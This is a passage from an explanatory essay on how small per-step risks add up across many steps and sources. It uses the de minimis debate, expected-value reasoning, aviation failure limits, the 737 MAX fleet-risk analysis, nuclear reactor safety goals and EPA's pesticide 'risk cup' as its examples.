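Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown. But if your opponent at poker is dealt a better hand than yours, bad luck is enough to explain it. Unlike probabilities, degrees of abnormality don't add up. Finding either kind of asbestos is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind, so it no longer matters how we divide the outcomes.

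This removes the inconsistency, but it can mean ignoring a large cumulative risk. If a disaster at any one of 1,000 steps would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so would a disaster somewhere among them, even if its probability is 63%. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, similarly object that the rule could ignore a high probability of someone dying. They add that the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. Extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than moderate levels.

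Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, make a more practical case for the principle. They argue that it is useful and point out that risk analysts commonly use it. Their case has some merit, because if very small risks cost much more to remove than larger ones, ignoring the small ones may lead to the same decisions as a full comparison of costs and benefits, with much less work.

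But some small risks are easy to remove. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer. Ignoring the difference means treating the paints as equally good, when the safer one is obviously better. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) considers ignoring a risk only when there is strong evidence that it's small. That doesn't help either, because in the asbestos example we can know all the probabilities exactly and still get different answers for "blue or brown" and "asbestos".

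### Counting the benefits

The strongest reply to the puzzle is that we should weigh a risk against what we gain by taking it, rather than judge it by its size alone. If we do, it doesn't matter whether we look at one step or at all of them.

Suppose that buckling a seat belt takes five seconds and halves the chance of death, and that a death takes away forty years of life. On a single trip, the belt saves about 180 seconds of life on average. Over 40,000 trips, it saves about 2,000 hours for about 56 hours of buckling. The time saved is 36 times the time spent, however many trips are counted. A driver who refuses the belt for one trip but wants it for a lifetime has ignored this ratio and looked only at the size of the risk, which grows with the number of trips.

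The mathematical reason is that expected values add:

E[V1 + V2 + … + Vn] = E[V1] + E[V2] + … + E[Vn]

V1 is the value the first step adds, counting harms as negative, and E is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The equation holds even if the steps depend on each other. If every term on the right is positive, so is the total. A series that is bad on average must therefore contain at least one step that is bad on average.

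A series of acceptable risks can be acceptable as a whole even when it is almost certain to cause harm somewhere. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in a million and saves one in 10,000. Ten million doses will almost certainly kill someone. But on average they will kill about ten people and save about a thousand, so the whole programme is worth running, just as each dose is worth giving.

The reply works even for our 1,000 steps. Suppose each step brings a benefit of 2 units, and a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and end the series. A 0.1% chance of disaster is an expected loss of 1 unit, so each step is worth taking. The project gets through about 632 steps on average, with an expected benefit of about 1,265 units and an expected loss of about 632. The whole project is therefore worth undertaking, even though it will probably end in disaster.

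If that seems absurd, it may be because the numbers are unrealistic. They make the disaster only 500 times as bad as one step is good, which is far too low for anything like the end of civilisation. If the disaster meant a loss of more than 2,000 units, even the first step would fail the test. Somebody who is sure that the whole project is a terrible idea therefore has reason to recheck the figures for each step.

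### What the sum can leave out

This reply doesn't resolve the puzzle for risk thresholds, which limit risk regardless of the benefits. When AI developers judge each new model against a threshold, for example, passing doesn't show that the benefits of releasing the model exceed the expected harm.

The sum also has to include everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a developer gains 2 units from each release and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, while everyone else would lose a million. If each release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the developer gains 1 unit per release on average, but the world as a whole loses 999. A developer who counts only its own gains and losses would therefore accept every release, even though each one is unacceptable when everyone is counted.

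Even a complete sum may not settle what we are permitted to do to other people. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith notes that many philosophers believe we have a right not to have others expose us to a risk of harm, though it's hard to work out what this right involves. In his earlier paper, he says most of us would drive to a pharmacy to get a friend some painkillers, despite the tiny risk of killing someone on the way. But we wouldn't get the painkillers by entering a stranger in a lottery where the losing ticket means death, even if the stranger's chance of dying were smaller. Adding up lives and headaches can't explain why we would do the first but not the second.

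Some harms are easy to miss when we look at one step at a time. In the earlier lake example, a factory that counts only dead fish will find nothing wrong with any of the first 80 barrels, although each one reduces how much more the lake can absorb before fish die.

Benefits can also overlap. Suppose ten companies are each about to release an AI system that would discover the same cure, worth 5 units, and each release has an expected harm of 1 unit. Each company calculates a net benefit of 4 units, and all ten go ahead. Together, the releases produce 5 units of benefit and 10 units of expected harm. The equation still holds, but the companies used the wrong numbers because they counted the same cure ten times. If they released their systems one after another, the first release would have a net benefit of 4 units and each later one would have a net loss of 1.

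### One bet or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson described the opposite puzzle in a 1963 paper on what he called a fallacy of large numbers. He had offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. This sounds sensible, because a hundred bets win $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

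Samuelson proved that the colleague was inconsistent, provided he would refuse the single bet however much he had won or lost so far. After 99 tosses, the last one is a single bet, so he would refuse it. He must therefore prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. If he does want the hundred, he must be willing to accept a single bet in at least some circumstances.

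If you would always take the next 0.1% risk, however many you had already survived, then you should prefer 1,000 steps to 999, 999 to 998, and so on down to zero. You should therefore prefer taking all 1,000 steps to taking none, despite the 63% cumulative risk. If you don't, you ought to refuse at least one of the steps.

Risks of catastrophe differ from favourable bets, though, because later successes cannot undo a catastrophe. A gambler who loses one toss can win the money back on later tosses, so a long series of favourable bets makes an overall loss less likely, whereas a long series of risks of catastrophe makes a catastrophe more likely.

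Samuelson's proof assumes that we should judge a series by what we would choose at each step. The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether we should judge the whole policy instead. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), she imagines an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. In a single emergency, it seems reasonable to save the one. But over a hundred independent emergencies, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and is very unlikely to save fewer than 100.

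Thoma argues that the right choice may depend on whom the system is acting for. A person using it once faces a single gamble, while its designer or a regulator is in effect choosing for all hundred cases. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible on average will take the gamble in either position. The position matters only to people who would accept a lower average in exchange for more certainty, and she doesn't think it's easy to say which position should count.

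Considering catastrophic risks together calls for more caution than considering each one alone. A developer considering one release can truthfully say that it carries only a 0.1% risk. Only someone who can decide about all 1,000 releases can choose whether to accept the combined 63% risk, and there may be no such person if the releases come from many independent companies.

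## How does aviation divide one limit among many parts?

One regulator can judge all the parts of an airliner's design together. An airliner has so many systems that each could be acceptably safe while the aircraft as a whole was not. Regulators therefore start from a limit for the whole aircraft and divide it among the ways its systems could fail. This gives a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

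### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were writing safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The history appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The reasoning was roughly this:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of them, or one in every 10 million hours.
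3. In a new aircraft, all the catastrophic system failures together should be no likelier than that.
4. If an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The accident rate and the 10% were rough estimates from experience, but the figure of 100 was chosen for convenience. The Concorde standard had limited the total risk directly, at one in 10 million, and gave no figure for each catastrophic condition. Regulators found it onerous to analyse every hazard to check the total. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the European version of the guidance, explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until engineers have analysed all its systems together. So the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily", that there were about a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each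 an equal share of the total. Engineers can then check the brakes without waiting for the analysis of the autopilot.

Equal shares are simple but inflexible. An aircraft with one condition at five in a billion and 99 others at one in a trillion would exceed the limit for one condition, although its total risk would be about a twentieth of what regulators intended to allow.

The limit also applies to an average over the whole flight. EASA normally divides the probability of a failure during a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. A landing fault with a chance of five in a billion per flight therefore meets the limit on an aircraft that usually flies for five hours, but has five times the allowed probability on one that usually flies for one hour.

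The FAA requires more than meeting the numerical limit. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also rejects a favourable calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Too many conditions, or a shared cause

If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, each can meet its limit while the total risk is three times what was intended. The FAA may also accept a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. With 300 conditions at three in a billion each, the total would be nine in 10 million. System failures alone would then cause almost as many accidents per hour as all causes did when the regulators began.

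By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several conditions occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities, even if they share a cause. But, as with any layered safeguards, a shared cause can make the estimates of the individual probabilities wrong. If three flight computers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. A one-in-a-million chance of a software error that stops all three in that hour would be ten times the allowance for all the aircraft's systems.

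The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of whether failures are independent. Engineers look at what is installed close together, since a leak or loose cable could damage several systems at once. They also consider outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

Hidden failures have their own limits because a backup that broke months ago without anyone noticing offers no protection. Where a hidden failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic, EASA requires that the remaining risk of catastrophe be about 1 in 100,000 per hour or less once the hidden failure has happened. The hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure must also have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. These rules reduce the harm if one of the estimates behind the one-in-a-billion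 figure is badly wrong.

### How many accidents would the limit allow?

Regulators call a failure that meets the limit "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to occur during the whole life of all the aircraft of one type. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total. A failure condition at one in a billion per hour then has about a 5% chance of ever occurring, so it fits the FAA's description. But with 100 such conditions, we should expect about five accidents.

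Suppose the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. If every aircraft exactly met the intended total of one in 10 million per hour, system failures would cause ten catastrophic accidents a year. At the original rate of one per million hours from all causes, there would be 100 accidents a year, or about two a week.

The actual record became much better than that. Purser (2007) reported in the magazine *Wings* that scheduled US airlines had reached one fatal accident per 4.5 million departures. If the average flight lasted two hours, that is one per 9 million flight hours from all causes, close to what the British regulators were willing to accept from systems alone. At that rate, there would be about 11 fatal accidents in 100 million hours instead of 100.

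So the limit is a poor forecast of how many aircraft will crash, and the FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them since the Concorde era because they have produced acceptable safety in service when combined with fail-safe design and engineering judgement. Regulators also investigate after the first accident and can order changes to every aircraft of the type.

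### When traffic grows faster than safety

At a constant accident rate, twice as many flights mean twice as many accidents. For this reason, the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warned in the 1990s that commercial aviation accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007.

The subject had already become urgent in 1996, when TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people, and a ValuJet aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007). The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, declared a goal of zero accidents. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, led by Vice President Al Gore, thought a large cut in the accident rate was more realistic (*Final Report*, 1997). According to *Aviation Safety and Security*, GAO's testimony to Congress about that report, the commission's foremost safety recommendation was a national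 goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

Airlines missed the target of an 80% cut, which would have meant one fatal accident per 10 million departures, but they still became much safer. Purser reports that the three-year average rate fell by 65%, from one fatal accident per 2 million departures to one per 4.5 million. Those two rates imply a fall of about 56%, so some of the figures must be rounded or measured differently.

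The three-year average matters because fatal accidents are rare. If airlines have two a year on average, and the accidents are independent, about 14% of years will have none and another 14% will have four or more. A single good or bad year is therefore weak evidence about whether flying has become safer.

The commission's target was also a limit on the rate, not on the number of crashes. If the rate falls by 80% while traffic grows by half, the number of crashes falls by 70%. If traffic grows fivefold with the same fall in the rate, the number of crashes does not change.

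New kinds of aircraft can add to the total in the same way. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If these aircraft flew 10 million hours a year and each had 100 failure conditions exactly at the limit, they would add one catastrophic accident a year.

### Counting crashes over the life of a fleet

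Once aircraft are in service, the FAA does estimate a total. When engineers discover a fault, they calculate how many fatal accidents it would cause over the remaining life of every affected aircraft if nobody fixed it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress required after the 737 MAX crashes, gives the formula:

Fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × chance that an occurrence leads to an accident × severity

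Severity here is usually the share of people on board who would die. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has 60 million flight hours left, and a fault appears once every 10 million hours. We should expect six occurrences. If one in a hundred leads to a crash, and half the people on board die in that crash, the fleet risk is 6 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.03.

The FAA's guideline for passenger fleets is 0.02, so this fault would normally need correcting. The same fault in a fleet a tenth of the size would score 0.003 and pass, although each flight would be just as dangerous.

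A limit on total fleet risk alone could leave passengers on a few old aircraft badly exposed. Suppose five aircraft each have 5,000 flight hours left, and a fault gives everyone on board a 1 in 5 million chance of dying per hour. Over those 25,000 hours, the fleet risk is only 0.005. The FAA therefore has a second guideline of 1 in 10 million per hour for each person's risk, which this fault exceeds.

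The fleet guideline can be much stricter than the design limit. If a failure would kill everyone on board and has a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour, it reaches the guideline of 0.02 once the fleet has 20 million hours left to fly. With 100 million hours left, the same failure reaches 0.1, five times the guideline. The FAA doesn't treat this as a reason to reopen the original approval, and a draft revision of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* tells engineers not to use the method to validate or invalidate an earlier certification.

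### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA applied this method after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to handle such an emergency, and completed its risk analysis on 3 December.

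According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA found that even with the directive in force, the flaw could cause more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA assumed the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years, which meant roughly one crash every two years. The Columbian newspaper gives the exact projection as 15.4 crashes, about 770 times the guideline of 0.02.

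The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected to have ready by July 2019. In the five months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The decision looks less strange if we consider only the months before the expected fix. If all 4,800 aircraft would have flown for the full 30 years with the same risk each year, the 15.4 crashes imply about a 2.4% chance of another crash with 387 aircraft flying for seven months. That is still about 4.6 expected deaths, and the FAA's guideline is no more than three while a fix is under way. My estimate is too rough to show that the FAA exceeded its guideline, but it suggests that the short-term risk wasn't clearly acceptable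 either.

The FAA's estimate also depended on its assumption that only one in 100 pilots would fail to respond properly. The House Transportation Committee thought this far too optimistic, because a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic". One pilot's test can't establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to try other assumptions. If one pilot in ten failed to respond properly, the chance of a crash before July would rise from 2.4% to about 21%.

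The same investigation shows how a dangerous design can get past the one-in-a-billion limit when a failure condition isn't analysed properly. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers had identified that a single sensor could give bad data but hadn't included this in their failure analysis. They had also considered losing one sensor and then getting bad data from the other, but judged this extremely improbable and didn't try it in a simulator. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review.

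The fleet estimate also didn't determine who should act on it. Only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft type, and there is no numerical threshold for doing so. The National Academies thought there shouldn't be one, but considered it critical that the head of the agency see and understand the results when a fault could have serious consequences. The House Transportation Committee couldn't determine which senior officials had known about the MAX projection. According to HSToday, the inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions and review its numerical guidelines, and the agency agreed.

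The National Academies found no documented rule for when or how to add up the risks from several faults in the same type of aircraft. If a type had 50 unrelated faults, each with a fleet risk just under 0.02, each could pass, even though together they would add up to almost one expected accident that killed everyone on board. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association for makers of aircraft parts, announced the draft revision of the handbook. The draft still defines fleet risk as the harm from one specific condition.

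## What do nuclear safety goals allow across all reactors and years?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has a well-known benchmark for accident prevention: each reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. *Core damage* means that the fuel overheats so badly that it starts to melt or break apart. One reactor running for one year makes a *reactor-year*, so 100 reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 of them. If every reactor is exactly at the benchmark, the chance of at least one core-damage accident is

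1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4000 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three.

Core damage is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency at a single plant. Engineers estimate it by *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, trace the combinations of failures that could follow, and add up the frequencies of the combinations that lead to core damage.

### A tenth of a percent for the neighbours

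The benchmark isn't one of the NRC's formal safety goals, which concern people's health. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains how the agency settled on them in 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The policy has two numerical limits:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
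- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for new types of reactor turns these into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

Both limits apply to each individual's risk, and neither caps the total number of deaths. Suppose 100 plants each have 50,000 people living within ten miles. If every plant were at the cancer limit, the expected toll among these residents would be ten deaths a year, compared with about 10,000 from other cancers. That average could come from one accident per century that kills a thousand people.

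The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in 1985 that the cancer limit was a goal for individual risk, not societal risk, because it didn't depend on how many people were affected. The committee's own 1980 proposal had included limits on deaths across society and had given extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. But those limits were per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year, so the total number of deaths allowed would also have grown with the industry.

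### How a fleet-wide target became a per-reactor one

Some early proposals started from a limit for all reactors combined. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only about once in several decades across all the reactors expected to operate. It translated this into a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident per century on average, and 300 reactors would have one about every 33 years.

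General Atomic, a reactor company, also considered the projected lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. It gave events with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a 50% chance of happening at some point in that lifetime, and considered it 99% certain that events rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year would never happen. These odds roughly fit a programme of 7,000 reactor-years, in which the chance of at least one event would be 50% at the first frequency and 0.7% at the second.

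The NRC adopted the figure of 1 in 10,000 for a trial period in 1983 without tying it to a number of reactors. The final policy replaced it with a broader aim of reasonable assurance that no severe core-damage accident would happen at any US plant. The figure returned in 1990, when the Commission's secretary called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations in a memo, *SECY-89-102*, but said that the NRC should not impose it as a requirement (Chilk, 1990). A staff paper, NRC (1997), explains that the goals were originally for judging regulations in general, not for decisions about particular plants.

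The benchmark now affects particular plants. If a reactor's risk of core damage is above 1 in 10,000 and its operator uses a risk assessment to request a licence change, the NRC expects the change to lower that risk or leave it the same. The NRC staff also tried to write the figure into the policy. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998) asked the Commission to approve possible changes, but in 2001 the Commission declined to issue a revised statement.

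A one-in-three chance of an accident hardly seems like reasonable assurance that none will happen. However, the 33% applies only if every reactor is exactly at the benchmark. The NRC also uses average estimates, and compounding an average of uncertain rates overstates the total chance of an accident. If there's a 90% chance that every reactor's true rate is 1 in 100,000 per year, and a 10% chance that a flaw in the analysis makes it 91 in 100,000, the average is still 1 in 10,000, but the total chance over 4,000 reactor-years is about 13%.

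Core damage also doesn't have to harm anyone outside the plant, because the reactor's containment building may hold the radioactive material in. The NRC therefore has stricter guidelines for releases. In 1986 it proposed a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a "large release", but its staff couldn't find a practical definition of the term and gave up in 1993. The staff later adopted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a "large early release", which is one that happens before people nearby can evacuate.

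| Guideline per reactor-year | 100 reactors for 40 years | 440 reactors for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 83% |
| Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | 3.9% | 16% |
| Large release, 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The last column assumes a fleet roughly the size of the world's, though other countries have their own rules. Reactor designers have aimed for a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000, which would cut the first row to 3.9% and 16%. The Commission applauded that goal in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement.

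### The 45% estimate

The risk across all reactors became a political issue in the mid-1980s. In June 1985, GAO sent Representative Edward Markey, of the House energy committee, a report on probabilistic risk assessment and its large uncertainties. That year the NRC also submitted estimates of the chance of a core melt, and in August its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was asked in a letter to explain such figures.

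The following May, soon after the Chernobyl disaster, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* reported that analyses of several American plants indicated about a 45% chance of a meltdown at one of the country's 100 plants within 20 years. The article accused the NRC of drifting towards deregulation. It noted, for example, that the Commission had rejected improvements at the Indian Point plants in New York that would have halved their risk of a severe accident.

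A 45% chance over 2,000 reactor-years implies a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, three times the benchmark. If every plant had been at the benchmark, the chance would have been 18%.

The NRC replied to the August letter that even a single short-term death was less likely than a core melt. That is a fair point about containment, but it doesn't make a meltdown less likely. In 1990, the NRC answered another letter about the chance of a meltdown in the next decade by advising "considerable caution" in relying on averages from its 1985 estimates.

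Such caution makes sense when only a few plants have been studied. Suppose analysts study ten plants and find a risk of 1 in 10,000 at nine of them and 21 in 10,000 at the tenth. The average is 3 in 10,000, which gives a total risk of 45% if it holds for the whole fleet. But if the other 99 of the 100 plants are all at 1 in 10,000, the true total is about 21%, and bringing the bad plant into line with the rest would lower it to 18%.

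No American power reactor melted down in the next 20 years. The chance of this was 55% under the 45% estimate and 82% at the benchmark, so the clean record favours the benchmark's lower risk, but only slightly.

### Counting actual meltdowns

The worldwide record has more data, but people disagree about what to count. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. With about 450 reactor-years of operation each year, that rate would mean a meltdown roughly every four years. The article argues that the present risk is much lower, because most of the ten happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental research reactors, and technology and regulation have improved since.

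SciTechDaily describes a narrower count that covers only major accidents at civilian reactors. It includes one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 3,625. The researchers rounded this to one per 5,000 and concluded that the risk was 200 times higher than a US estimate. But that estimate, which must have been about one per million reactor-years, was for meltdowns that escape containment. The rounded rate is only twice the core-damage benchmark.

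Even that gap depends on how we count Fukushima. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and meltdowns were independent, the chance of four or more in 14,500 reactor-years would be only about 6%. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima shared a cause. If we count them as one accident, the total is two, and the chance of two or more is about 43%. So the record of major accidents is poor evidence that the average reactor is worse than the benchmark, although it is good evidence that several reactors can fail together.

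A larger dataset of more than 200 nuclear accidents of all sizes helps a little. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed it and tried to control for the industry's responses to earlier disasters. They estimated that an accident as costly as Three Mile Island (about $10 billion) was more likely than not every 10 to 20 years, and one on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima once or twice a century. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* adds that accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl but have been fairly constant in frequency since. The drop supports the objection to using old accidents, but the fairly constant rate since then does not support the idea that reactors keep getting safer.

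For a fleet of 440 reactors, the Sussex study's 50% chance over 10 to 20 years is a rate of between 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 12,700 per reactor-year. Accidents would happen about that often if every reactor only just met the American benchmark. The benchmark therefore allows roughly the level of risk that Spencer Wheatley, the study's lead author, called "extremely high". The comparison is rough because the study measured costs, not core damage.

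### Several reactors on one site

If six reactors at one site each meet the benchmark exactly, the people who live next to the site are exposed to a combined core-damage risk of up to 6 in 10,000 a year. Over 40 years, the chance of core damage at the site is about 2.4% if the accidents are independent, compared with 0.4% for a single reactor.

This means that reactors can each meet the NRC's guidelines while their site exceeds the limits in its health goals. The staff chose the guideline of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release because a reactor at that level would just meet the limit on early deaths. If six reactors on one site were all at the guideline, their neighbours could face up to about six times the intended risk, or 0.6% of the risk from other accidents instead of 0.1%.

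If the main danger is a shared cause, such as a tsunami, an accident at a six-reactor site may be hardly more likely than at a single reactor. But it would be far larger, and the staff would have to deal with six emergencies at once. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed for cooling, and three of the site's six reactors melted down within days of each other.

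After Fukushima, the NRC required American plants to prepare for a loss of power at every reactor on a site at the same time, but it didn't change its safety goals. The goals also set no limit on contaminated land or other economic damage, which can be enormous even when few people die. In 2012 the staff offered the Commission several options, including a new policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. Most of the advisory committee wanted to explore such changes, but in 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

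Regulation has moved somewhat towards limits for whole sites. In 2020, the NRC endorsed an optional method for licensing new types of reactor that sets health limits per plant-year instead of per reactor-year, and a plant can contain several reactors. For existing plants, the core-damage benchmark still applies to each reactor.

### Britain's tolerable risks

British regulators set some of their targets for everything on a site. Their approach goes back to a framework that the Health and Safety Executive published in 1988, after a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. It divides risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is normally intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, so staying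 under the upper limit isn't enough by itself.

The framework also covers harm to society, separately from the risk to any one person. For accidents at a nuclear site that would eventually kill 100 or more people, the regulator's upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year, and its objective is 1 in 10 million. These figures apply to the whole site, however many reactors it has.

Adding a site raises the national total. Ten sites at the upper level would together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, or 0.4% over 40 years, and 20 sites would have twice the risk. At the lower objective, the risk from ten sites over 40 years would be about 1 in 25,000.

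### Changes to the American rules

The American safety goals had not changed between 1986 and August 2025, when the NRC published its history, but the agency has since proposed major changes to reactor rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports a plan to drop the 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, writes that the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements and make more use of risk estimates at both existing and new plants.

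New rules could change the fleet's total risk even if the goals stay the same. If the core-damage risk at each of 100 reactors rose from 1 in 20,000 a year to just under 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one core-damage accident over 40 years would rise from 18% to about 33%, and every reactor would still meet the benchmark.

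## Where have regulators capped the total from many sources?

The NRC's benchmark applies to one reactor at a time, so the risk from the whole fleet can grow as companies build more reactors. Some regulators have tried to cap the total from many sources directly, but not all of the caps have held. The caps also differ in what counts toward the total, who divides it among the sources, and what happens once it is used up.

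### The risk cup

A family might eat traces of an insecticide on fruit, drink a little more in well water, and breathe in some after spraying the kitchen for ants. The combined exposure could be unsafe even if each one were safe alone. Yet attention had historically focused on single chemicals and single routes of exposure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* (2002).

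The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made EPA add up people's exposures to pesticides. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998), in *The Food Quality Protection Act*, describe the new standard as a reasonable certainty of no harm from "aggregate exposure", meaning exposure to one pesticide by every route. The standard applies when EPA sets a *tolerance*, the maximum residue that may legally remain on a food. The law also tells EPA to consider pesticides together if they have a common mechanism of toxicity, meaning they harm the body in the same way. EPA calls this second total "cumulative risk", but it is a sum of doses and does not measure the chance of at least one catastrophe.

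EPA describes the safe amount of total pesticide exposure as a "risk cup". Food supplies about 80% of a typical American's pesticide intake, and drinking water and use around the home supply the rest, according to *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, a guide from the farm safety database NASD. If total exposure exceeds the safe amount, EPA must reduce the tolerances, which are the legal limits on pesticide residue in food.

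Suppose two insecticides damage nerves in the same way, and a child takes in 60% of the safe dose of each. Either would be acceptable on its own, but together they reach 120% of the limit. EPA adjusts for toxicity before adding pesticides together, so a milligram of one that is twice as toxic counts as two milligrams of the other. Once the total reaches the limit, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new product that would add to it must wait until some other use is reduced or ends, even if the new product is no more dangerous than those already on sale.

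EPA began with the organophosphates, a group of insecticides that block an enzyme the nervous system needs. The law required EPA to give priority to the pesticides that appeared to pose the greatest risk, and the summary of its 2002 assessment gives the organophosphates as an example. The work took most of a decade. EPA's *Common Mechanism Groups; Cumulative Exposure and Risk Assessment* lists a preliminary assessment in December 2001, a revised one in June 2002 and an update in August 2006. EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) notes that August 2006 was also the legal deadline for reviewing every tolerance that existed when the law passed.

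EPA began reducing exposure to organophosphates before it had finished calculating their combined risk. In 2000, for example, the makers of chlorpyrifos, one of the most widely used organophosphates, agreed to stop selling it for nearly all home uses and for use on tomatoes. Most other farm uses continued. By 2006, after many such cuts, EPA concluded that the remaining organophosphates together met the safety standard.

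The cap removed real exposures, but it protects people only from the harm that EPA measures. EPA had judged organophosphates by their effect on the nerve enzyme. Later studies suggested that chlorpyrifos might harm children's developing brains at doses too low to affect the enzyme much. If so, total exposure could be well under the cap and still harm children. In 2021, under a court order, EPA revoked all the tolerances for chlorpyrifos on food, but a different court overturned that decision in 2023.

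The total also depends on which pesticides count toward the same limit. EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk* describes the test as applying to a group of pesticides that act the same way in the body. The N-methyl carbamate insecticides block the same enzyme as the organophosphates, but their effect wears off faster, and EPA assessed them separately. Someone could therefore be exposed to 90% of the limit for each group without exceeding either.

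### A limit for each person and a lower one for each source

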